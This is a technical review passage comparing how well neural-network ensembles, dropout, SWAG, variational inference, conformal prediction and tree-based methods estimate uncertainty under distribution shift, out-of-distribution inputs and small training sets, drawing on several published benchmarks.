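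VGG16 would have been a poor choice for estimating uncertainty with dropout. Repeated passes through the network gave almost identical outputs on all three datasets, even after Henne and colleagues added more dropout layers. They suspect that such a large network learns many redundant routes to the same answer on these fairly easy images, so switching off units changes little.

The evidential results for traffic signs are missing because neither network trained well with that method. The white paper attributes this to unstable training. The method's inability to learn from examples without evidence could have contributed, since 43 classes are harder to learn than ten, but nobody has tested this explanation on these networks.

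The curves have no error bars, and Henne and colleagues don't report how much the curves would change if the networks were retrained. Even with a fixed network, the choice of test images adds noise. On 10,000 test images, a remaining error rate of 2% has a margin of about 0.3 percentage points either way. A rate of 0.1% means ten errors, with a margin of about six. The ensemble's lead on all three datasets is therefore more convincing than the order of the methods behind it. On the traffic signs, for example, dropout ranks last in the white paper, while the original paper describes the three methods behind the ensemble only as quite close.

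The remaining error rate also counts all mistakes equally. Confusing two speed limits adds as much to it as overlooking a stop sign, although the study's premise is that some mistakes are far more dangerous than others.

Fraunhofer's *How to teach an AI to question itself*, an article for general readers, says the CIFAR-10 results could suggest using ensembles if there is enough computing power, and learned confidence if there is not. It adds that the results are less clear on other datasets, and that the differences between methods change with the network design and under distribution shift. Henne and colleagues' 2020 study provides no evidence about shift and leaves OOD detection to future work.

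### The follow-up on unfamiliar images

Later in 2020, members of the same group tested whether the same kinds of uncertainty estimate can reject images that belong to none of the training classes (Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*). According to the white paper, they trained three network designs (VGG16, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet) and paired each training set with a foreign one.

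| Training images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| German traffic signs | Belgian traffic signs |
| NWPU-RESISC45, aerial photographs | Another split of the same collection |

The remaining error rate suits this test because each unfamiliar image that passes the threshold counts as an error. Suppose the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from the earlier example are mixed with 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and 300 of those pass. Added to the 20 confident errors on familiar images, they make 320 errors among 2,000 images, and the remaining error rate rises from 2% to 16%. If all 1,000 unfamiliar images passed, the rate would be 51%, a worst case that the white paper's graphs include for comparison. An ideal method would reject all the unfamiliar images, leaving only those 20 errors.

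Ensembles again did best throughout, but evidential learning now came a close second, after the group fixed the problems with training it. Its better results on unfamiliar images fit Shen and colleagues' later argument that evidential methods mainly work as OOD detectors. The improved training or the different networks could also explain the change in rank.

No method reliably detected unfamiliar images by itself. Schwaiger and colleagues report that the uncertainty estimates could detect some of these images with a reasonable loss of accuracy. The white paper adds that every method missed a significant share of them unless the threshold was so high that it also rejected many good answers. It concludes that reliable detection needs other, more specific measures. For its later work on object detection, the group chose ensembles and looked for ways to reduce their computation.

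## Later tests on naturally occurring shifts and small datasets

Deep ensembles usually came first in the 2019 comparison, but most of its shifts were artificial. Real data change in other ways, for instance when a wildlife camera moves to another forest. Developers now also train networks differently, often by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large general dataset and training it further on their own task.

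Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested whether the ranking holds under these conditions. They name RETINA, a 2021 medical benchmark by Band and colleagues, as the work closest to theirs. Band and colleagues compared several Bayesian methods, and ensembles of them, on two large image datasets for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and included shifted data. Seligmann and colleagues wanted more varied data and more attention to calibration.

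### Natural shifts and the signed calibration error

They took their data from WILDS, a collection of ten datasets from real applications in which the test data differ from the training data. They used six of these for their main comparison. Five are classification tasks, for which they fine-tuned pretrained networks.

| Dataset | Task | Shifted test data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph (182 classes) | New camera locations | ResNet-50 |
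| FMoW | Name the building or land use in a satellite image (62 classes) | Other years, scored on the worst of five world regions | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | Name the genetic treatment from a picture of cells (1,139 classes) | Other experimental batches | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | Comments that mention particular demographic groups, scored on the worst group | DistilBERT |
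| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers | DistilBERT |

DistilBERT is a small pretrained language network. The sixth task is to estimate the wealth of places in Africa from satellite images.

ECE can't show whether a network is too confident or not confident enough, because it uses the absolute gap in each bin. Seligmann and colleagues drop the absolute value:

signed ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)

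Without the absolute value, the bins no longer affect the result, and the signed error equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. It is negative when the network is overconfident on average and positive when it is underconfident. A single network on the shifted animal photographs had an accuracy of 0.708 and a signed error of −0.140, so its average confidence was 0.848.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the signed error. Suppose half of a network's predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 70% of the time. The ECE is 0.1 but the signed error is zero. In these experiments, the signed error was nearly always close to plus or minus the ECE, because most networks erred in one direction on almost all their predictions. The paper's tables show that most of the satellite networks were overconfident,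 although a figure caption describes them as underconfident.

### Image networks

Ensembles of five networks did best on all three image classification tasks. The table gives accuracy and signed calibration error on the shifted images.

| Method | Animals | Worst satellite region | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8%, −0.140 | 31.0%, −0.526 | 8.3%, −0.262 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.0%, −0.138 | 30.7%, −0.520 | 8.3%, −0.288 |
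| SWAG | 73.3%, −0.117 | 30.8%, −0.500 | 8.6%, −0.301 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 71.8%, −0.093 | 30.6%, −0.448 | 3.8%, −0.045 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2%, −0.015 | 34.2%, −0.271 | 12.2%, −0.061 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 76.2%, −0.033 | 33.8%, −0.270 | 12.6%, −0.078 |

The deep ensemble removed most of the overconfidence on the animal photographs but only about half of it in the worst satellite region, where its average confidence was 0.61 and its accuracy 0.34. Adding a SWAG spread around each member helped only slightly. Dropout, which came second on CIFAR-10 in 2019, hardly differed from the single network.

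Last-layer variational inference had the best calibration figure on the cells, but its accuracy was less than half the single network's. Its signed error was small because it was rarely confident. NLL is more informative. Assigning the same probability to all 1,139 treatments would score 7.04. The single network did worse than this, at 7.20. Variational inference scored 6.84 and the deep ensemble 5.68.

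The last-layer Laplace approximation was also unreliable. It reduced the signed error on the animals to −0.052, but its accuracy in the worst satellite region was 21.2%. Drawing 1,000 samples from its distribution instead of the usual ten raised this only to 24.3%.

Seligmann and colleagues also report that ensembles were less accurate than single networks on unshifted animal photographs, but this is doubtful because their table appears to contain an error. It lists the deep ensemble's accuracy as 75.2% on both shifted and unshifted photographs, while the single network's is 70.8% on shifted photographs and 81.3% on unshifted ones. Most of the other ensembles also have nearly identical figures for the two sets.

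For the wealth estimates, they trained networks from scratch and checked how often the true value fell inside the predicted interval at ten levels of confidence. The average gap between the stated and actual frequency was 0.38 for a single network and 0.28 for a deep ensemble. All methods were overconfident. Rank-1 variational inference was the best calibrated of the main methods, with a gap of 0.21. Like BatchEnsemble, it multiplies shared weights by short lists of numbers, but it learns a probability distribution over those lists. The correlations between predicted and true wealth were too noisy to separate the methods.

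The researchers left a seventh dataset, tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection, out of the main comparison because batch normalisation caused most of the drop in performance on the shifted images. This network component rescales its inputs, normally using averages it stored during training. When the researchers used the averages of the current test images instead, the gap between ordinary and shifted performance disappeared. Comparing uncertainty methods on those images would mostly have measured how each method interacts with batch normalisation.

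They also ran the methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and compared the predictions with those of Izmailov and colleagues' posterior samples. Under the heaviest corruption, an ensemble of variational networks matched the samples' predictions most closely and had 65.7% accuracy. The deep ensemble matched them less closely but had 73.3% accuracy, while the samples themselves had 59.2%. A closer approximation to the posterior therefore did not mean higher accuracy here, which agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' own results under corruption.

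### Text networks

On the two text tasks, ensembles brought almost no improvement over a single network. Each cell again gives accuracy and signed calibration error.

| Method | Comments, worst group | Comments, all groups | Reviews by new reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0%, −0.353 | 91.6%, −0.012 | 65.5%, −0.067 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9%, −0.349 | 91.6%, −0.010 | 65.9%, −0.058 |
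| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6%, −0.417 | 91.8%, +0.006 | 65.7%, −0.019 |
| SWAG | 44.8%, −0.184 | 87.7%, +0.152 | 63.9%, +0.031 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 53.7%, −0.361 | 91.8%, −0.056 | 69.5%, −0.154 |

The single network was well calibrated over all comments, but in the worst group its accuracy was below 50% while its average confidence was 0.77. Temperature scaling could not fix this, because a single T that suits all comments would be close to 1 and would leave confidence in the worst group almost unchanged.

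Seligmann and colleagues call SWAG the best-calibrated method for text. In the worst group of comments, it halved the overconfidence. But it also lowered confidence on the other comments, where the single network's confidence had been about right, and it was underconfident by 15 points overall. Its accuracy over all comments fell by four points.

Variational inference, the hardest method to get working in 2019, was the most accurate here, but it was very overconfident on the reviews. An ensemble of networks with variational last layers reduced this overconfidence and had the best NLL on the reviews (0.748, compared with 0.800 for the ordinary deep ensemble). This was the only clear case in which ensembling helped with text.

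Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because all the members started from the same pretrained weights and settled in the same region of low loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because their ensembles for animals, satellite images and cells also started from shared pretrained weights, with only a new random last layer for each member, and worked well. Training was also similar in length, at 84,000 updates for the comments and 97,000 for the animal photographs. The cause is probably the tasks or the language network. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may not extend to other language networks.

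They also looked into why variational inference was more accurate. Weaker regularisation made the single network more accurate on the comments, but still less accurate than variational inference. Applying dropout or SWAG to only the last layer also left them less accurate than variational inference on the reviews.

### Architecture, pretraining and corrections

Minderer and colleagues had already found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that calibration depends heavily on a network's architecture. The newest image networks they tested, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Neither network size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences.

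Roschewitz and colleagues trained some of their 420 networks from random weights and fine-tuned others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated on both ordinary and shifted images, whichever correction method the researchers used. A separate test indicated that the improvement came from pretraining, not from the larger size of these networks.

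Their eight tasks covered many kinds of natural shift. In some, the test images showed different subgroups of the same broad classes, such as other varieties of an animal, or came from new camera locations. The four medical tasks involved changes in mammography scanners, in chest X-ray equipment and patients, in eye cameras and locations, and in tissue staining. In the last task, the networks learned from photographs and then classified other types of image.

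Roschewitz and colleagues first compared ways of improving calibration during training. Label smoothing makes the training labels less certain. At their setting of 0.05, with 17 classes, the true class gets a target of 0.953 instead of 1, and each other class gets 0.003 instead of 0. Entropy regularisation favours more evenly spread class probabilities. They also tried focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

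For networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing and entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. It halved the ECE on two tasks. Neither technique was as consistent alone. But when the researchers also applied a correction after training, none of the special training losses consistently beat the ordinary loss.

Energy-based calibration, a newer correction, uses each image's logits to choose a separate temperature for that image. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it did not differ significantly from older methods when they too were given the unrelated texture photographs that helped single networks under shift. Its apparent advantage on corrupted images had therefore come from these photographs, which it normally uses, and not from its more complicated formula. Ordinary temperature scaling with the photographs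 was the most consistent choice for networks trained from scratch.

The textures helped even with medical images, which look nothing like them. Using about a tenth as many textures as ordinary validation images generally gave a good compromise between calibration on ordinary images and on shifted ones. The textures probably help by lowering the network's confidence, which would also explain why calibration on ordinary images often got worse. Another method, which adjusts the temperature according to how unusual an image's features are, helped a lot on the mammograms but little on many other tasks, and sometimes made results worse.

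Roschewitz and colleagues also formed ensembles from three of their trained networks, drawn at random. The ensembles were better calibrated than their members on both ordinary and shifted images, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results. The researchers advise correcting each network before averaging, although correcting the average afterwards gave better calibration on ordinary images.

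Correcting the average's confidence can harm calibration under shift, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that on ordinary images each member is calibrated, and their average has 80% confidence and 85% accuracy. Under shift, the average's confidence falls to 74% and its accuracy to 70%, so it is overconfident by 4 percentage points. A correction fitted to the average would raise its confidence on ordinary images to 85%. If this also raised its confidence under shift to 79%, the ensemble would be overconfident by 9 points there, because the correction would have removed the underconfidence that partly offset the effect of the shift.

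This may also explain why adding textures often made the ensembles worse. Averaging already lowers confidence, and the textures lower it further. Jordahn and colleagues' ensembles had a similar problem when each member had its own fully tuned spread.

### Sleep recordings

Most of this evidence comes from photographs and medical images. Sørensen and colleagues tested nine methods on electrical recordings from rodents, which a network must label as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained two networks, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, on recordings from ordinary mice. The shifted data were 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy and four groups of four to eight recordings each, all from other laboratories. One of these four groups also had a different genetic background, and another consisted of rats.

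The nine methods were last-layer Laplace, two forms of variational inference, SWAG, the averaged weights at SWAG's centre, a noisy sampling method, deep ensembles, and ensembles of each of the two SWAG variants. Each ensemble had ten members. The table gives the NLL for some of the methods, with scores on shifted data averaged over the five groups.

| Method | U-Sleep, ordinary | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, ordinary | CNN-GRU, shifted |
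|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 | 0.157 | 0.396 |
| Variational inference | 0.213 | 0.415 | 0.172 | 0.390 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.137 | 0.361 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.141 | 0.347 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.136 | 0.352 |

The deep ensemble had the best NLL on shifted recordings with both networks. It also lowered the Brier score on those recordings from 0.242 to 0.162 for U-Sleep and from 0.215 to 0.187 for CNN-GRU. Temperature scaling again helped only a little. Variational inference made the NLL worse on ordinary recordings but better on shifted ones.

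Sørensen and colleagues nevertheless rank the ensemble of SWAG networks first overall, because its average rank across the shifted groups and networks was 4.7, against 6.2 for the deep ensemble. Both results can be true, since an average score gives more weight to groups where the differences are large, while an average rank counts only the order within each group. The evidence therefore doesn't clearly favour either kind of ensemble. A single SWAG network is a reasonable compromise when only one training run is possible.

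They conclude that Bayesian averaging helps modestly on ordinary recordings and more under shift, and that most of the gain comes from averaging separately trained networks. Models with better class probabilities were not always better at detecting shifted recordings. When entropy was used to tell shifted recordings from ordinary ones, U-Sleep's AUROC rose from 0.72 with a single network to 0.83 with the best ensembles. Two older sleep-scoring programs reached 0.86 and 0.88, although their NLL under shift was much worse.

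Entropy was less useful for finding passages that two human scorers had labelled differently. The AUROC stayed between 0.71 and 0.77 for all methods, and splitting the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts did not consistently improve it. Scorers may disagree because the recording or the scoring rules are ambiguous, and averaging more networks would not remove that ambiguity.

In the ImageNet tests by Hofman and colleagues, evidential methods did worse than a single ordinary network at rejecting likely errors and were among the worst at detecting images quite different from the training images. In the follow-up to Henne and colleagues' study, by contrast, evidential learning came a close second on unfamiliar images.

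### Small training sets

All these comparisons used networks trained on large datasets, but in fields such as drug discovery or rare diseases, a researcher may have only 50 labelled examples. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparisons between methods are reliable on small datasets. Their test examples came from the same source as the training examples, so the study measures the effect of scarce data, not of shift.

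They compared six methods on one artificial and four real regression datasets: a single network, dropout, SWAG, variational inference, deep ensembles and conformal prediction, which builds intervals from errors on held-out data. For training sizes from 30 to 500, they drew 50 random training sets of each size, trained every method on each one, and scored it on the same test set. Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower for better forecasts:

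CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the predicted probability that the value is at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least the true value y and 0 otherwise. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

Zhan and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the 50 scores of each method. The model separates each method's average score from the effect that a lucky or unlucky training set has on all the methods, and from the remaining noise. They used it to calculate the probability that dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble.

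| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yachts | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the energy data, the probability falls from 1.000 with 50 examples to 0.019 with 200. Each figure combines 50 training sets, so an unusual sample is unlikely to explain the drop, and the better method does seem to change with the amount of data. However, ensembles were better on the small yacht dataset and dropout stayed ahead on the robot data at every size, so dropout's advantage is not explained by scarce data alone. On the concrete data with 200 examples, even 50 repetitions were not enough to establish which method was better.

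The probability of 1.000 refers to the average scores over 50 experiments, and the ensemble could still score better in a single experiment. On the artificial data with 50 examples, dropout's average CRPS was better than the ensemble's by about 0.015. The scores varied between training sets, with standard deviations of 0.015 for dropout and 0.017 for the ensemble. If we treat these variations as independent, the difference between the two scores in a single experiment has a standard deviation of about 0.023, which is larger than the average difference. Averaging over 50 experiments reduces this standard deviation to about 0.003, so the order of the averages is almost certain.

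Zhan and colleagues calculate that a single new experiment would have only a 72% chance of correctly ranking dropout above the other method. Raising that chance to 80% would take at least 200 training examples.

Their table of mean CRPS values shows the ensemble ahead of dropout on the artificial data at 30 examples (0.223 to 0.240) and behind it at 50 (0.206 to 0.192), although they say this reversal is invisible in the means. A researcher could miss the same pattern in a single run, where the noise is much larger.

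NLL varied much more between training sets than CRPS did, especially for single networks, which sometimes predicted far too small a variance. SWAG's training often failed on the smallest sets, and its results exclude the failed runs, which makes it look more reliable than it was.

The studies of natural shift also repeated their experiments, but mostly by retraining on the same data with different random seeds. For the animal photographs, Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks and left out a different one for each ensemble, so any two ensembles shared four of their five members. Sørensen and colleagues drew their ensembles from a pool of 20 networks and warn that the resulting intervals are probably too narrow. These repetitions don't measure how much the scores would change with a new training set. The change should be smaller than in Zhan and colleagues' experiments because there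 are many thousands of examples, but small gaps, such as the one between the deep ensemble and the ensemble of SWAG networks, remain uncertain.

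## Trees and neural networks tested on the same shifted data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested both trees and neural networks under shift in their preprint *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, which compares 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The image and text benchmarks compared only neural networks. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) covers both boosted trees and neural networks, but its training and test data come from the same source.

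### Prediction intervals and coverage

The task in each dataset is to predict a number, such as the strength of a concrete specimen, so each method gives a prediction interval instead of class probabilities. The interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, here 95%. Coverage is the share of test examples whose true value lies inside their interval. If 80 of 100 true values do, coverage is 0.80, below the target of 0.95.

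A method could reach full coverage with intervals so wide that they are useless. Lawal and colleagues therefore also report the average width and the Winkler score, a proper score for intervals (lower is better). For a 95% interval from l to u, it is

score = (u − l) + 40 · (distance from the true value to the interval)

The distance is zero if the true value lies inside the interval. An interval from 30 to 50 megapascals scores 20 if the true strength is 45, and 20 + 40 × 3 = 140 if it is 53.

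### How the three levels of shift work

For each dataset, Lawal and colleagues chose a variable along which an engineer might use a model beyond its data. For concrete this is curing age, since builders approve a mix on the basis of early tests but need to know its long-term strength. The 1,030 specimens give three tests:

1. **No shift.** The researchers take the specimens that cured for up to 28 days and split them at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.
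2. **Soft shift.** They assign every specimen to the training or the test side by chance, with a training probability of 1 / (1 + exp(1.5z)). Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of the age exceeds the average. A specimen of average age has a 50% chance of going into training, and one that is a standard deviation older has an 18% chance. Both sides include all ages, but the test side is older.
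3. **Hard shift.** They train on specimens up to 28 days old and test on the 281 older ones.

The hard shifts in all seven datasets are as follows.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training side | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
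| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Naval | Wear of a turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Jet engines | Remaining life | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before December 2004 | December 2004 onwards |

In the first five datasets, every shifted example lies outside the training range. In the engine and air-quality data, the inputs mostly stay within that range, but their relation to the value being predicted changes. For example, as winter comes and the air sensors age, the same sensor reading corresponds to a different carbon monoxide level.

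The researchers tuned every method on the training side only, as an engineer would have to before deploying a model. They repeated each experiment five times with different splits and starting weights.

### The methods, and how conformal prediction works

Variational inference, dropout and deep ensembles of five networks each produce a mean and a standard deviation, and the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Quantile networks predict the two ends of the interval directly.

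There are three plain tree methods. A quantile forest stores the training outcomes in its leaves. For a new input, it collects the outcomes that share a leaf with that input and uses their 2.5% and 97.5% points as the ends of its interval. LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, trains a separate model for each end. The upper model's loss counts an underestimate 39 times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, so the best prediction is the value that 97.5% of outcomes stay below. NGBoost uses boosted trees to predict the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve.

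Lawal and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process, whose intervals widen with distance from the training data, and four versions of conformal prediction. Conformal prediction corrects another model's intervals using examples kept out of that model's training. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the researcher collects the model's errors on these calibration examples and uses a high percentile of those errors as the margin around new predictions.

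Suppose there are 99 calibration errors, and the 95th smallest is 8 megapascals. The interval for a new specimen is the prediction plus or minus 8 megapascals. If the new specimen comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This argument works for any model, but inaccurate models get wider intervals.

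The condition can fail even without shift. The jet-engine data contain many rows from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues drew calibration rows at random, leaving other rows from the same engines in the training set, split conformal prediction covered 90% of the test points. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, it covered 96%. A model makes smaller errors on engines it has trained on, so the margin calculated from the randomly drawn rows was too small for new engines.

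Conformalised quantile regression starts from the LightGBM intervals and widens them by an amount learned from calibration examples. Conformal prediction can also scale a Gaussian process's intervals. The fourth version of conformal prediction gives the calibration examples different weights. None of the four uses a neural network, so we can't tell from the study whether a conformal network would have done better than conformal trees.

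### Coverage at each level

The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets. The worst subgroup is the part of the test data with the lowest coverage, such as one band of curing ages. Width is a fraction of the full range of true values.

| Method | Model | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
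| Dropout | Network | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | Network | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Quantile network | Network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Quantile forest | Trees | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| LightGBM quantiles | Trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| NGBoost | Trees | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Split conformal | Trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
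| Conformalised quantiles | Trees | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal | Trees | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

The weighted method's figures cover only the points for which it gave a finite interval, which under hard shift were few.

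Without shift, coverage fell below 0.95 for the three plain tree methods and slightly exceeded it for variational inference, dropout and ensembles. The quantile network also fell short, so the type of model only partly explains the low coverage. Methods that directly predict the ends of the interval describe the noise in the data but leave out uncertainty about the model. They also depend on rare outcomes. The yacht data has 154 training rows, so only about four values lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, and LightGBM's coverage on that data was 0.68. Conformal correction largely fixed the low coverage, raising LightGBM's average from 0.81 to 0.96.

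Under soft shift, the deep ensemble covered 91% of all points but only 81% of those in the worst subgroup. The quantile forest covered 87% in its worst subgroup, more than any of the networks. For the concrete, yacht and ship data, the subgroups are bands of the shifted variable, so the poorly covered examples are often those furthest from the training data.

Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval had coverage between 0.40 and 0.75. Dropout and the ensemble had higher coverage than any tree method, but part of the ensemble's advantage came from wider intervals. To see whether any method was better overall, Lawal and colleagues ranked the 11 by Winkler score on each dataset and applied a Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They detected no difference (p = 0.63). A tree-based method had the best score on four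 datasets, a network on two and the conformal Gaussian process on one.

With seven datasets, such a test can easily miss a real difference, so the methods may not be equally good. The test also found no significant difference without shift (p = 0.23) or under soft shift (p = 0.24), so the result doesn't show that hard shift erased an earlier ranking. The training sets had at most 3,000 rows and all the networks had two hidden layers, so the methods might compare differently with more data or larger networks.

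Coverage depended more on the kind of shift than on the method. It averaged 0.46 across the 11 methods on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 0.81 on the engine and air-quality data.

### Why the intervals fail

Tree intervals stop changing beyond the training range for the same reason that a tree's class probabilities do. In the energy data, heating load rises with the area of glass, and the models were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing. At 40%, the quantile forest still predicted 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the average load it had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Its intervals didn't change either, and they contained only 2% of the true values. Conformal correction raised the coverage of tree methods to no more than 4%, because its margin was based on data for which the predictions were still good. On the yacht data, where resistance rises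 steeply with speed, every tree-based method had zero coverage.

Constant predictions can be more accurate than extrapolated ones. Under hard shift, split conformal prediction, NGBoost and the quantile forest had the smallest average errors, at about 0.18 to 0.19 of the full range of values, compared with 0.36 for the deep ensemble. The ensemble's networks continue straight lines beyond the data. This worked fairly well for the energy data, where the ensemble predicted 24.5, but it can produce large errors when the real trend bends. The trees' intervals, however, didn't widen to reflect their errors.

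The ensemble's intervals did widen where its errors were larger, but they were still too narrow. The rank correlation between width and error, which is 1 if both put the examples in the same order, had a median of 0.65 across the datasets. If an ensemble gives margins of 2 and 6 for two predictions with errors of 5 and 15, the larger margin goes with the larger error, but both intervals miss the true value. Tripling the margins would fix both, though finding that factor would take labelled examples from the shifted data. Lawal and colleagues didn't test whether a factor fitted on the training side would work. For the forest and LightGBM, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so widening all their intervals by the same factor would not make the widths much more informative.

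The Gaussian process had high coverage mainly because its intervals were very wide. How fast they widen depends on the kernel, the formula for how similar two inputs are. Tuning on the training side can't show which kernel suits the region beyond it. On the naval data, the default kernel's intervals covered every shifted point but were twice as wide as the full range of true values. The kernels chosen by tuning lowered the conformal version's coverage from 1.00 to 0.54 on the naval data but raised it from 0.25 to 0.72 on the energy data. Across all the tuned methods, gains on the training side predicted gains without shift and under soft shift, but not under hard shift (correlation 0.04).

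Trees avoid their main weakness when inputs stay within the training range. One test on the air-quality data used every hour from December to March. Monthly coverage was 0.86 to 0.93 for the conformalised trees, 0.77 to 0.84 for the deep ensemble and 0.69 to 0.74 for the Gaussian process. Coverage had been at least 0.93 for every method on held-out hours from before December, so the earlier results gave no sign of the drop.

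### Why weighted conformal prediction mostly abstains

Weighted conformal prediction is meant to correct for shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. The ideal weight of an input is its probability density in the new data divided by its density in the training data. Lawal and colleagues estimated this ratio by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from unlabelled test inputs.

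The new example has a weight too, and since its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinitely large. A finite 95% interval is possible only if the new example has at most 5% of the total weight. If 99 calibration examples and the new example each have a weight of 1, the new example's share is 1%. If its weight is 10 instead, its share is 10/109, or about 9%, and the interval becomes infinite, which the researchers count as abstaining.

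Under extrapolation, the classifier can easily separate the two groups, and a new input far outside the training range gets a huge weight. The method abstained on 98% of the shifted points in the five extrapolation datasets, and on an average of 85% across all seven datasets. The training data couldn't justify a finite interval for such points, so abstaining is sensible, but someone then needs another way to make the decision. The few finite intervals weren't always reliable. In the concrete data, the method gave them for about eight specimens per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

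It also abstained on 76% of the yacht points and 54% of the energy points under soft shift, where the training data do cover the whole range. Uneven weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. Its effective size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

A hundred equal weights give an effective size of 100. If ten of the weights are 10 and the other ninety are 1, the effective size is only 33. Even with equal weights, fewer than 19 calibration examples can't give a finite 95% interval, because the new example alone would hold more than 5% of the total weight. The effective size was 7 for the yacht data and 12 for the energy data. The method abstained slightly more often when Lawal and colleagues supplied the exact weights, so errors in the estimated weights did not cause the abstentions.

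Weighting by inputs can't correct a change in the relation between inputs and answers. On the jet engine data, the method gave finite intervals for 63% of the shifted points, and 97% of those intervals contained the true value. But no guarantee applied, and the results might have been worse with a different new fault.

### Weather forecasts from boosted trees

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger test of trees under natural shift. Its weather section has ten million rows, each with 123 measurements and forecasts, from about 8,000 weather stations. The models predict the temperature and one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation. They train on data from September to early April in tropical, dry and mild climates. The most strongly shifted test data come from May to July in snowy and polar climates.

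The main weather results compare single boosted-tree models with ensembles of ten. On shifted data, the root mean squared error for temperature rose from 1.60 to 2.60 degrees for a single model and from 1.52 to 2.37 degrees for the ensemble. In the classification task, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 46.7%.

Malinin and colleagues also measured how well each model's uncertainty identifies its errors. They replaced predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain, and plotted how the squared error fell. The area under this curve is smaller if the model is more accurate or if it identifies its worst errors sooner. On the full test set, the ensemble reduced the area by 42%, from 2.32 to 1.34, while its squared error was only about 14% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from better uncertainty estimates.

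Disagreement among the boosted models was better than the total variance at separating shifted from ordinary weather, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.66 for temperature, but the total variance was slightly better at finding inaccurate predictions.

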